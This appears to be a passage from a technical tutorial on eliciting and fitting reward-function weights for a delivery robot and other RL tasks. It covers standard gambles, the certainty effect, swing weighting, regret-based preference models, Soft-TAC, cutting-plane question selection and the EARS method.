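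Using minutes as the unit also keeps the numbers readable. On the health researchers' scale, with the collision run at 0 and a normal delivery at 1, a cancelled run would be worth 0.999 and a 40-minute delivery about 0.9997. Every difference that matters on an ordinary day would be in the fourth decimal place. For a similar reason, *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* sets the gap between death and the next-worst state to 1 while estimating values, and rescales them afterwards. Otherwise, rounding errors could make different states look equal.

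### A choice the operator has not considered

The weights now imply answers to questions that nobody asked. Suppose the direct route to a customer takes 20 minutes, with a 2 in 10,000 chance of a collision. A detour adds 5 minutes and cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000. If any collision still happens after 10 minutes, the expected returns are

$$\text{direct: } 0.9998 \times 60 - 0.0002 \times 59{,}940 \approx 48.0,$$

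$$\text{detour: } 0.9999 \times 55 - 0.0001 \times 59{,}940 \approx 49.0.$$

The robot should take the detour, and it should accept any detour of up to about 6 minutes for the same reduction in risk. The designer describes the two routes, without the scores, and asks the operator to choose.

If the operator prefers the direct route, $c$ has to be below about 49,900, which contradicts the 59,930 from the gamble. Either answer could be wrong, so the designer can show the operator both and restate the route choice over 10,000 trips, where the detour adds about 50,000 minutes and prevents one collision on average. An operator who still prefers the direct route may want to withdraw the answer about the gamble. The designer can then lower $c$ to, say, 49,000 and explain that the robot will set out on a normal delivery whenever the chance of a collision is below about 1 in 818.

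The operator may also stand by both answers for a reason that the variables don't cover, such as that the detour might pass under bedroom windows at six in the morning. The designer should then add a variable for noise, because lowering $c$ would give the right answer for this route but make the robot less careful everywhere else.

Small errors in the answers can have large effects. If the operator's true limit is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, $c$ roughly doubles, to 119,930. If a delivery is worth 100 minutes, a normal delivery has a return of 80 and the same gamble gives $c$ = 79,910. It is safer to treat 59,930 as roughly 60,000 and to ask more questions where a decision depends on the exact figure.

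### Certainty and small probabilities

So far the operator's answers have only been imprecise, but people also give answers that no set of weights could fit. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that has become the standard example. Suppose one ball is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls.

| Option | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
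| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C. A and B give the same prize for balls 12 to 100, as do C and D, so those balls shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven balls, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Preferring A to B and D to C breaks the independence axiom, and no utility function can reproduce those preferences.

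In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave 72 people a milder version with imaginary money. The first choice was between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain 2,400. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. This time 83% chose the chance of 2,500. If $u$ is the value of a sum and $u(0) = 0$, the majority's first choice means that $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$, and its second choice means the opposite. Kahneman and Tversky called this extra attraction of sure outcomes the *certainty effect*.

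The robot's gamble is open to the same effect because it compares a cancelled run, which is perfectly safe, with a run that isn't. The operator may reject risks that they would accept if both options carried some risk, which would make the collision weight too high. The designer can check for this by asking about two detours. One cuts the chance of a collision from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the other cuts it from 1 in 10,000 to zero. With fixed weights, each reduction is worth about 6 extra minutes. If the operator would accept up to 3 extra minutes for the first and 15 for the second, their answers imply collision weights of about 30,000 and 150,000.

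Most of the robot's decisions on the road will be between two small risks, so the answer about reducing a risk is probably the better guide. The operator might also value certainty itself, because the company could then advertise that its robots have never hit anyone. That record belongs to the whole fleet, so it should have its own variable. A heavier penalty for every collision would represent it badly, because only the first collision breaks the record.

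Small probabilities can also distort people's answers. Kahneman and Tversky gave 66 people a choice between a 45% chance of 6,000 and a 90% chance of 3,000, and 86% chose the 3,000. When the choice was between a 0.1% chance of 6,000 and a 0.2% chance of 3,000, 73% chose the 6,000. In both cases one prize was twice as large and half as likely, but when the chances were tiny, people seem to have ignored the difference in odds and compared the prizes. An operator may likewise treat "1 in 10,000" and "2 in 10,000" as about the same, and notice only the five extra minutes.

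People may also give a tiny probability too much weight. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, 83% preferred losing 5 for certain to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same. But 72% also preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5, so dislike of risk can't explain both choices. Since the errors can go in either direction, the designer can't correct the collision weight by a standard factor.

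One remedy is to describe risks as numbers of events, as with the 10,000 trips. Another is to replace one gamble at long odds with two at shorter odds. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* describes interviews that used this *chained* version as well as the ordinary one, because the participants were facing a potentially terminal diagnosis. To chain gambles for the robot, the designer needs an outcome worse than a cancelled run but better than a collision, such as a breakdown that strands the robot until a van fetches it.

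1. The operator finds a 1 in 20 chance of a breakdown, with a normal delivery otherwise, as good as cancelling. If a breakdown has a return of $-b$, then $0.95 \times 60 = 0.05\,b$, so $b$ is 1,140.
2. The operator finds a certain breakdown as bad as a gamble with a 1 in 50 chance of a collision and a normal delivery otherwise. Then $-1{,}140 = 0.98 \times 60 - 0.02 \times (10 + c)$, so $c$ is 59,930.

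The answers agree with the direct gamble because 1/20 times 1/50 is 1/1,000. Most people have a better feel for 1 in 20 and 1 in 50 than for 1 in 1,000. But errors multiply too, so if the operator overstates both probabilities by 20%, their product is 44% too high.

### Importance without a range

Many designers would simply ask the operator how important each outcome is, but they can't turn the answers into weights without knowing what range of each outcome the operator had in mind. Suppose the operator divides 100 points by importance, giving 60 to avoiding collisions, 30 to deliveries and 10 to speed. If the operator was thinking of trips that vary between 15 and 25 minutes, the 10 points for speed cover 10 minutes, so a minute is worth 1 point and a delivery is worth 30 minutes. If the operator was thinking of trips that vary between 10 and 70 minutes, the same 10 points cover 60 minutes,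 and a delivery is worth 180 minutes.

An operator who thought carefully would give speed more points when the range was wider. People often adjust too little or not at all, because they answer a general question about whether speed matters. An operator who says "safety is more important than speed" hasn't given a weight, and might well refuse to add an hour to every trip to prevent one collision in a million trips.

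*Swing weighting* states each variable's range in the question. The designer writes down a worst and a best realistic level for each variable, and asks the operator to imagine a run with every variable at its worst. The operator then chooses the one variable they would most want to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and the operator rates the others in proportion. The designer divides each variable's points by the size of its swing to get a weight per unit, then divides every weight by the weight of a minute to restore the usual scale.

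| Swing | Points | Size of swing | Points per unit | In minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel undelivered → delivered | 100 | 1 delivery | 100 | 80 |
| Collision risk 1 in 1,000 → none | 75 | 0.001 collisions | 75,000 | 60,000 |
| 60 minutes → 20 minutes | 50 | 40 minutes | 1.25 | 1 |

These answers agree closely with the earlier ones, which real answers rarely do. The collision row uses the average number of collisions per run, so the operator compares a change in risk with a change in minutes rather than "a collision" with "a minute" in the abstract. The designer can check whether the operator is considering the range by repeating the exercise with a worst-case trip of 100 minutes. This doubles the swing in trip time, so it should get 100 points. If it still gets 50, a minute is worth only 0.625 points, a delivery appears to be worth 160 minutes, and the operator isn't taking the range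 into account.

Swing weighting doesn't remove the certainty effect, since the table includes a swing to no risk at all. A designer who suspects that effect could end the swing at a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of zero.

### Judging clips of behaviour

The comparisons between short clips of behaviour that RLHF relies on are easy to collect, but their meaning depends on what people are judging.

Most RLHF methods assume that people compare the sums of the rewards in the two clips. Knox and colleagues, in their work on models of human preference, proposed that people instead compare *regret*, a measure of how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return still achievable from state $s$. For a clip of $T$ steps in which nothing happens by chance,

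$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\right).$$

Suppose the robot starts 20 minutes from a customer, so $V^*(s_0)$ is 60. In one clip it drives towards the customer for two minutes, and in another it drives away for two minutes. The rewards add up to −2 in both clips, so summed reward doesn't distinguish between them. The best achievable return from the end of the first clip is 62, so its regret is $60 - (-2 + 62) = 0$. From the end of the second it is 58, so the regret is 4. Anyone would prefer the first clip, as the regret model predicts.

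When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected return with that of the best available action, so that luck doesn't count. Suppose the robot takes an 18-minute short cut through a crowd, with a 1 in 500 chance of a collision, and no collision happens. Its return is 62, compared with 60 for a normal 20-minute delivery. But the expected return of the short cut is about −58, so taking it was a bad decision. Someone comparing clips of the two deliveries will choose the short cut if they judge results, but the normal delivery if they judge decisions. If they judge decisions and the program treats their choice as a comparison of summed rewards, it will rate a 20-minute delivery above an 18-minute one.

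Judgements of summed reward, like rankings of sure outcomes, can fail to determine the weights. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to give a win or a reward of −10. The risky action is a mistake if the win is worth 9 and the best choice if it is worth 11, but people who compare the summed rewards of clips of the agent's behaviour would rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases. People who judge by regret would prefer the safe clip to both risky clips at 9, and both risky clips to the safe one at 11, so their answers show whether they would take the gamble.

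Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based judgements of every pair of clips are enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Alignment also requires the reward function to rank all the other policies correctly.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching online subjects a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road. Coins and roadblocks had small effects. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. They measured each model's average prediction error on preferences they hadn't used to set its scale. The error was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for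 guessing. Roughly, the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of 57%, and the summed-reward model 54%. Regret is the better description here, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The game also had no randomness, so the experiment couldn't show whether people ignore luck.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the preference model. They used similar grid games, taught everyone the same reward function, and tested whether each intervention moved answers towards a chosen model.

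| Intervention | Subjects per group | Moved towards summed reward? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the sum or the regret of each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, then judging another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Showing the numbers is possible only when the researcher already knows the reward function, so it wouldn't help a designer who is looking for the weights. Rewording the question is easier. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random teleports, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to direct attention to where each clip left the vehicle. The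 answers moved significantly towards regret instead, which was not the aim. These results show that wording can matter, but with nine or ten people per group, they are too weak to justify recommending a particular wording.

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by showing complete runs that start in the same place. Knox and colleagues point out that summed reward and regret then give the same preferences, provided nothing happens by chance. When chance matters, a single clip can't show the odds, so the designer should state them or describe the results of a thousand runs under each policy. Collecting enough comparisons by hand soon becomes tedious, but a program can choose the most informative ones.

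### Several stakeholders

People other than the robot's operator also have a stake in its collisions. Suppose a residents' association answers the same questions, and its answers imply a collision weight of 600,000 minutes, compared with about 60,000 for the operator. Before combining the two weights, the designer should find out why they differ. The operator may be thinking of a bumped shin and the residents of a broken hip. If so, giving minor and serious collisions separate weights might remove most of the gap.

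If a real difference of values remains, the weights can be averaged, but the result depends on the unit. With minutes as the unit, the average is 330,000 minutes per collision. With a collision as the unit, a minute is worth 1/60,000 to the operator and 1/600,000 to the residents, and the average is 11/1,200,000, or one collision for about every 109,000 minutes. A 20-minute detour that prevents one collision in 10,000 trips is worth taking under the first average, where the reduction in risk is worth about 33 minutes, but not under the second, where it is worth about 11.

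Averaging in minutes assumes that a minute of the robot's time matters as much to the residents as to the operator, which is doubtful because the residents aren't waiting for the robot. Averaging in collisions assumes that a collision matters equally to both, although only the residents are likely to be hit. The two parties' answers can't show how much a minute or a collision matters to one party compared with the other, because each person's preferences determine only the ratios between their own weights.

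Harsanyi originally proved his theorem about weighted sums for groups of people, with the members' values in place of the outcome variables. If all the members have linear reward functions over the same variables, a weighted sum of those functions is also linear, so the group can still use a weighted sum of outcomes. But the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each member should get. Somebody has to decide that, and choosing a unit and taking the average sets the weights implicitly.

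Knox and colleagues suggest a reward function for driving that measures the expected change in net profit across all stakeholders. It converts other outcomes into money according to what people would pay for them. They were surprised by how many of these conversions already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Adding up money across people isn't neutral, however, because it counts a dollar equally for everyone, and rich people can pay more to avoid the same injury. Using one official figure for every life avoids this problem for deaths, but not for delays and discomfort.

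Averages also reward exaggeration. If the residents claimed a weight of 6 million, the average in minutes would rise to about 3 million. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people do change their answers when they believe the answers will train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they want. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. With three stakeholders at 20,000, 60,000 and 600,000, it stays at 60,000 however high the largest weight goes. If the stakeholders disagree only about the collision weight, the median also matches what a majority would choose between any two policies. This no longer holds when they disagree about several weights, because majorities can then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

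Whatever rule the designer chooses, it helps to keep each group's answers separate until the end. *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals* compares the values that patients, professionals and the public give to the same five health states, so readers can see where the groups disagree before anyone combines the values. The robot's designer can compare policies in the same way, and may find that the operator and the residents would choose the same route on most streets. Where they would choose differently, the designer may not need a single set of weights. Knox and colleagues suggest that a driving system could observe which stakeholders' interests apply in its current setting, so that one reward function covers them all. The robot could use the residents' collision weight on residential streets and the operator's in the company's yard, if both had agreed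 on the boundary.

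## Fitting the weights by algorithm from many comparisons

The delivery robot's reward function has only two ratios to find, so an interview with the operator was enough. A task with ten outcome variables has nine ratios, and it is easier to let a program choose the comparisons and calculate the weights from the answers.

### Each answer rules out some weights

Suppose another operator, in a more spread-out town, values a delivery at 93 minutes of the robot's time but has never put a number on it. A program is given only that the value lies between 0 and 160 minutes. For each question, it sets the trip length to the middle of the remaining range, and the operator chooses whether to send the robot or cancel.

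| Trip length (minutes) | Answer | Remaining range (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Send | 80–160 |
| 120 | Cancel | 80–120 |
| 100 | Cancel | 80–100 |
| 90 | Send | 90–100 |
| 95 | Cancel | 90–95 |

Each answer halves the range, so five questions narrow it from 160 minutes to 5. Five more would narrow it to less than 10 seconds, although few operators could answer that precisely.

The same idea works for several unknown weights, because each preference still gives a linear inequality. If someone prefers option A to option B, their weights $w$ satisfy $w \cdot (x_A - x_B) > 0$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ list the outcomes of each option and the dot stands for the weighted sum. With three weights, the points where this sum is zero form a plane through the origin, and the person's weights must lie on the side where it is positive. The weights that agree with every preference so far make up the *feasible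 region*.

For the first operator, we can fix the weight on minutes at −1 and draw the region on paper, with the value of a delivery, $w$, on one axis and the collision weight, $c$, on the other. The region has four sides, each set by one answer from the interview.

| Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Sends the robot on a 60-minute trip | $w > 60$ |
| Cancels a 100-minute trip | $w < 100$ |
| Refuses a normal delivery with a 1 in 100 chance of collision | $c > 99w - 1{,}990$ |
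| Accepts a normal delivery with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision | $c < 9{,}999w - 199{,}990$ |

If a delivery is worth 80 minutes, these answers leave $c$ anywhere between 5,930 and 599,930.

The last two answers are about gambles. Most fitting programs use comparisons between sure outcomes instead, which work badly for collisions. If an operator would rather cancel a run than have a 20-minute delivery with a collision, that shows only that $c$ is above 60. Arriving at 59,930 would require comparing a collision with something equally bad, such as about 749 undelivered parcels at 80 minutes each. The operator would have to compare two years of service, one with an extra collision and the other with 749 more undelivered parcels, and decide which was worse. Hardly anyone could say whether the right number was 749 or 400. With fixed weights, an equivalent question is whether one undelivered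 parcel is worse than a 1 in 749 chance of a collision, which is much closer to a decision the operator actually makes.

### A linear program for consistent answers

If the answers contain no mistakes, any point in the feasible region will do, and a *linear program* can find one. This is a standard type of problem in which a computer looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use one with these conditions:

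$$\begin{aligned}
w \cdot (x_A - x_B) &\ge \epsilon && \text{if the person prefers A,}\\
w \cdot (x_A - x_B) &\le -\epsilon && \text{if the person prefers B,}\\
w \cdot (x_A - x_B) &= 0 && \text{if the person is indifferent,}
\end{aligned}$$

together with a limit on the size of the weights. The small margin $\epsilon$ is there because weights of zero would otherwise pass, by making every comparison a tie. The size limit is there because multiplying all the weights by ten would satisfy any margin.

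The margin and the limit can conflict if the units are badly chosen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a margin of 0.0001 and keep each weight between −1 and 1. If the robot's collision weight is −1, the weight on a minute is about −0.000017, so 5 extra minutes change the return by less than the margin. An operator who truthfully prefers a 20-minute delivery to a 25-minute one would then rule out their own true weights. Counting collisions in thousandths solves this, because deliveries then have the largest weight and the weight on a minute is about −0.0125.

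A linear program normally returns one of many sets of weights that fit the comparisons. To see how much the weights can vary, the designer can fix the weight on minutes and run the program twice more for each other weight, once to find the smallest value that fits and once to find the largest. If a weight that affects important decisions has a wide range, the designer needs to ask more questions about it.

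If even one answer contradicts the others, no set of weights fits them all. That is a useful warning when there are twenty answers, but a tired person giving 2,000 answers will inevitably contradict themselves, so the designer needs a method that tolerates some contradictions.

### Treating mistakes as chance

The usual choice is the formula from RLHF, known as the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its advantage in return. Fitting it means minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which adds up minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual answer. If $d$ is the return of the option the person chose minus the return of the other, one answer contributes

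$$\log(1 + e^{-d}).$$

An answer that the weights predict easily adds almost nothing, and an answer that contradicts them strongly adds a lot.

In this model, scaling up all the weights represents a more reliable person. Suppose one delivery takes 5 minutes longer than another, and the operator picks the quicker one only 75% of the time. The weight on a minute is then about −0.22, because a difference of 1.1 in return gives that probability. A delivery worth 80 minutes has a weight of about 17.6. Dividing both weights by 0.22 converts them back to minutes.

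If the answers contain no mistakes, the fit never settles, because larger weights always make correct predictions more confident and so keep lowering the loss. The designer can stop the fit early or add a penalty for large weights. Either remedy is usually harmless, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

### Soft-TAC

A mistaken answer can do a lot of damage under cross-entropy, because its pull on the weights doesn't fade however strongly the other answers disagree with it. Muslimani and colleagues propose a different loss in their 2026 paper. It is based on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a score from −1 to 1 for how far a reward function's ranking of pairs agrees with a person's. A program can't fit weights to TAC by small adjustments, because a slight change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order and the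 score unchanged. Their *Soft-TAC* replaces the jump between right and wrong with a smooth curve:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{average of } \; y \tanh\bigl(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\bigr).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply. The loss is 1 minus Soft-TAC. The table compares the two losses for a single answer with $\alpha = 1$. "Pull" is how fast the loss changes with the return difference, and therefore how strongly the answer influences the weights.

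| Return of the chosen option minus the other | Cross-entropy loss | Pull | Soft-TAC loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Both losses respond to answers near a tie. If the weights disagree with an answer by 10, cross-entropy pulls on them with nearly full force, while Soft-TAC practically ignores the answer. (With $\alpha = 1$, the Soft-TAC loss is exactly twice the probability of the opposite answer under a Bradley–Terry model with doubled returns. So it penalises the probability of being wrong, where cross-entropy penalises the logarithm of the probability of being right.)

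Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems for the limit in which $\alpha$ grows without bound. If there are no mistakes and some available reward function agrees with every answer, then the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that agree with every answer. For linear rewards, these are the functions whose weights lie in the feasible region.

The other theorem concerns noise. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer to a particular pair with probability $\eta$. If $L$ is the loss for the right answer, the loss for the wrong one is $2 - L$, because the two always add up to 2. The expected loss is therefore

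$$(1-\eta)L + \eta(2 - L) = (1 - 2\eta)L + 2\eta.$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the expected loss still increases with $L$. If the error rate differs between pairs, some pairs count more than others, but weights that make $L$ zero for every pair still minimize the expected loss. Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this, because its losses for the two answers don't add up to a constant.

The guarantee of robustness to noise assumes unlimited comparisons and an infinitely steep curve, whereas the experiments used $\alpha = 1$. It also assumes that people are right more often than wrong on every pair. If most people make the same mistake, as they do with the certainty effect, Soft-TAC will learn it.

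A small example in the paper's appendix shows the effect of one bad label. Five items have feature values from 0 to 4, and the program fits a single weight from five comparisons. Four comparisons favour the higher value, and one wrongly favours 2 over 4. With cross-entropy, the wrong label balances the four right ones when the weight is about 0.53. With Soft-TAC, the weight had reached about 2.3 when training stopped. Any positive weight ranks the five items correctly, so both methods found the right order. The larger weight is useful only if the reward contains other terms that could outweigh this one.

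### Soft-TAC in experiments

Muslimani and colleagues compared the two losses in four simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, an agent lands a spacecraft between two flags. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. Gran Turismo 7 is a realistic racing game. The last column gives results for the reward function that comes with each task.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Built-in reward |
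|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander: share of landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher: final return (higher is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper: final return (higher is better) | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo: fastest lap, in seconds (lower is better) | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the racing result is statistically significant. The Lunar Lander weights came from 148 comparisons by one person, and the ten agents trained with each method varied so much that the gap between methods could easily be chance. In Reacher and Hopper, the reward was a neural network with no named outcomes, fitted separately to each of six or seven people's ratings. The gap was close to significant in Reacher and negligible in Hopper. The learned rewards led to much worse results than the built-in reward in both tasks, whichever loss was used.

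The racing experiment fitted one weight, for progress along the track, and left the other terms of the reward fixed. A computer generated 1,429 preferences by comparing lap times. The weight settled at about 0.5 with cross-entropy and averaged about 7 with Soft-TAC. Agents trained with the larger weight were faster and failed to finish a lap in about 1 of the game's 552 cars, compared with 11 for cross-entropy. Muslimani and colleagues attribute the gap to a few comparisons that the model got wrong, which cancelled out the effect of the rest under cross-entropy.

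However, the preferences themselves give little reason to choose the larger weight, because the two rewards ranked the pairs almost equally well, with TAC scores of 0.97 and 0.965. Soft-TAC tends to keep enlarging a weight, which helped here because the designer wanted more progress. A stakeholder who cared about the balance between speed and safety would need comparisons that distinguish a weight of 0.5 from a weight of 7.

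Another experiment in the same game fitted two weights, for overtaking and collisions, to 118 preferences for aggressive or timid driving. With Soft-TAC, the agents drove as intended, with aggressive agents averaging 24 collisions and timid ones 1. But the timid reward functions ranked more of the pairs wrongly than rightly, with TAC scores of about −0.27. The program kept both weights at or above zero, and the one for overtaking ended at zero, so the reward may have had no way to reflect a timid driver's dislike of overtaking.

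### Choosing the next question

Choosing pairs at random wastes many questions. Once the second operator's value for a delivery is known to be between 80 and 120 minutes, there is no point in asking about a 60-minute trip.

Shi and Knox say the method closest to theirs is one that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published in 2017. It also generated trajectories to ask about, and chose questions by how much of the feasible region the answers would remove. It estimated this by sampling and produced a probability distribution over weights.

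Shi and Knox replace the sampling with *cutting-plane* methods from optimisation. The program finds a central point in the feasible region, chooses a plane through that point, and makes up two outcomes whose difference corresponds to the plane. Whichever outcome the person prefers, their answer rules out a substantial part of the region. One choice of central point is the *analytic centre*, the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is greatest. For a single weight $w$ between 80 and 120, the analytic centre maximises $(w - 80)(120 - w)$, which gives 100, the midpoint. With several weights, the method extends the halving of a range to a shape with many sides.

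The number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log \kappa$, where $n$ is the number of weights and

$$\kappa = \frac{nR}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $R$ is the size of the initial region and $\epsilon$ is now the error the designer will accept. For the robot, with weights between 0 and 1 and an acceptable error of 0.01, $\kappa$ is 300 and $n \log_2 \kappa$ is about 25. The true number also depends on a constant that the bound doesn't specify.

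Units matter here too. If the collision weight is 1, the weight on a minute is only 0.000017, so an error of 0.01 would swamp it. An error of 0.000001 would be small enough, but $n \log_2 \kappa$ then rises to about 65. Counting collisions in thousandths and time in blocks of 20 minutes brings the weights to about 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and the larger error is acceptable again. (Shi and Knox's default region contains only positive weights, so the designer would count minutes and collisions avoided.)

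The bound depends on shrinking the region's volume, but a region with a tiny volume may still be long and thin. For example, the answers might fix the value of a delivery to within a second while leaving the collision weight anywhere between 6,000 and 600,000. Before stopping, the designer should check the remaining range of each weight and ask further questions about the weight with the widest range.

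Because the program makes up the outcomes, it can round its numbers and keep its examples realistic. If a delivery is worth 97.3 minutes at the central point, for example, a question comparing ten parcels with 970 minutes is close enough. The program has less freedom with collisions, because a comparison that doesn't use probabilities must include at least one whole collision, and therefore hundreds of parcels.

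### One wrong answer

Shi and Knox claim that their constraints are "guaranteed to be consistent and conflict-free", because the program never asks the same question twice. The constraints are indeed consistent, since every new plane passes through the inside of the feasible region and leaves some weights whichever way the person answers. But this also means that the program can't detect a mistaken answer.

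Suppose the operator who values a delivery at 93 minutes misreads the first question and cancels the 80-minute trip, but answers the rest correctly.

| Trip length (minutes) | Answer | Remaining range (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Cancel (mistake) | 0–80 |
| 40 | Send | 40–80 |
| 60 | Send | 60–80 |
| 70 | Send | 70–80 |
| 75 | Send | 75–80 |

The program ends with a band just as narrow as before, and no two answers conflict, but the true value is outside the band and no later question can correct this. The only sign of the error is that every answer after the first narrows the band towards the same edge.

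Asking about an 85-minute trip would reveal the error, because the band implies that the operator would cancel, but the operator would send the robot. An efficient program never asks this question, since the band already implies an answer. A designer should therefore set aside some questions to test the region. If a test fails, the designer can repeat the earlier questions, starting with those whose answers set the edge of the region.

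The more questions the operator answers, the more likely at least one answer is wrong. If the operator is wrong one time in ten, the chance of getting all five questions right is 59%, but for 25 questions it is only 7%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the chance for 25 questions to 49%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

Some mistakes do more harm than others. An operator who wrongly sends the robot on the 95-minute trip ends up with a band of 95 to 100, only 2 minutes above the true value. Most mistakes probably happen on close comparisons like this one, which become more common as a cutting-plane program goes on. The serious errors are questions misread early on. A Bradley–Terry or Soft-TAC fit to all the answers can recover from these, because no single answer permanently rules out any weights. It makes sense to choose questions with cutting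 planes while the region is large, then add some overlapping questions and fit the final weights with a method that allows for noise.

### Imagined outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill combine several of these pieces in a method called EARS (Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification), which produces a reward function without running the agent. Ordinary RLHF has to train an agent and record its behaviour before anyone can compare examples of that behaviour. This may be slow or dangerous when the agent is a robot or a medical device.

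It starts with a dialogue between two copies of a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with one playing the stakeholder and the other a facilitator. Following a fixed series of prompts, they list objectives, drop those the system can't measure, and write each remaining one as a short program that calculates a per-step term. For pandemic restrictions, the terms might include the share of people in a critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. The models also guess the lowest and highest total each term could reach over a complete run.

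EARS then makes up outcomes by picking a random total for each term from that term's range. It generates many pairs of outcomes, has a person compare the pair whose answer is least certain, updates the weights and repeats. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two terms, on the theory that a person can weigh one trade-off more easily than seven, though the experiments didn't test this.

When EARS assumes error-free answers, it measures uncertainty with a linear program. For each pair, it finds the largest and smallest difference in return that any feasible weights allow. If one is positive and the other negative, the better outcome depends on the weights, and the score is the gap between the two differences. Otherwise, the score is zero. For the second operator, with a range of 80 to 120, a 60-minute trip scores 0. A 100-minute trip scores 40 because its return could be anything from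 −20 to 20. An 81-minute trip also scores 40, with returns from −1 to 39, although the answer would probably remove only a small part of the range. This is because the score measures how much the return could vary, but not how evenly the question splits the feasible weights. When EARS allows for noise, it uses ten neural networks and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most, then fits the final weights with cross-entropy.

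Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing for diabetes, and self-driving cars in highway traffic. Each simulation had two "true" reward functions, to represent stakeholders with different priorities. The researchers scored each fitted reward function by its TAC with the true one on 500 simulated runs, and averaged the scores over three repetitions.

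In one set of tests, the answers came from the true reward function, with either 1,000 noiseless answers or 2,000 noisy ones. With the noisy answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic objectives and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin ones. On the traffic objective that rewards only speed, it scored 0.90 with either set. Reward functions written entirely by a language model scored at most 0.27 on the insulin objective that puts health first, even when the model had a detailed description of the true reward function. They did better than EARS on some easier objectives, scoring 0.84 on the cheaper-treatment objective and a perfect 1.00 on the fast-traffic one.

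The scores from these tests may be somewhat flattering. The true reward functions are calculated from every step of a run, so they can't be applied directly to imagined totals. The researchers therefore fitted a substitute that evaluates totals, using the same 500 runs that they later used for scoring.

In the other set of tests, a language model answered the questions, which avoids that problem. It worked from a written description of the objectives, and each answer was the majority choice from three attempts. The "realistic" descriptions resembled what a careful stakeholder might write. A model that had seen the formula wrote the "detailed" descriptions, which could include exact exchange rates. In one of these, an extra 1% of the population in a critical condition was as bad as the strictest lockdown. The table gives the TAC scores for five of the six objectives.

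| Objective | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: illness, severity and stability of rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cheaper treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | Near 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
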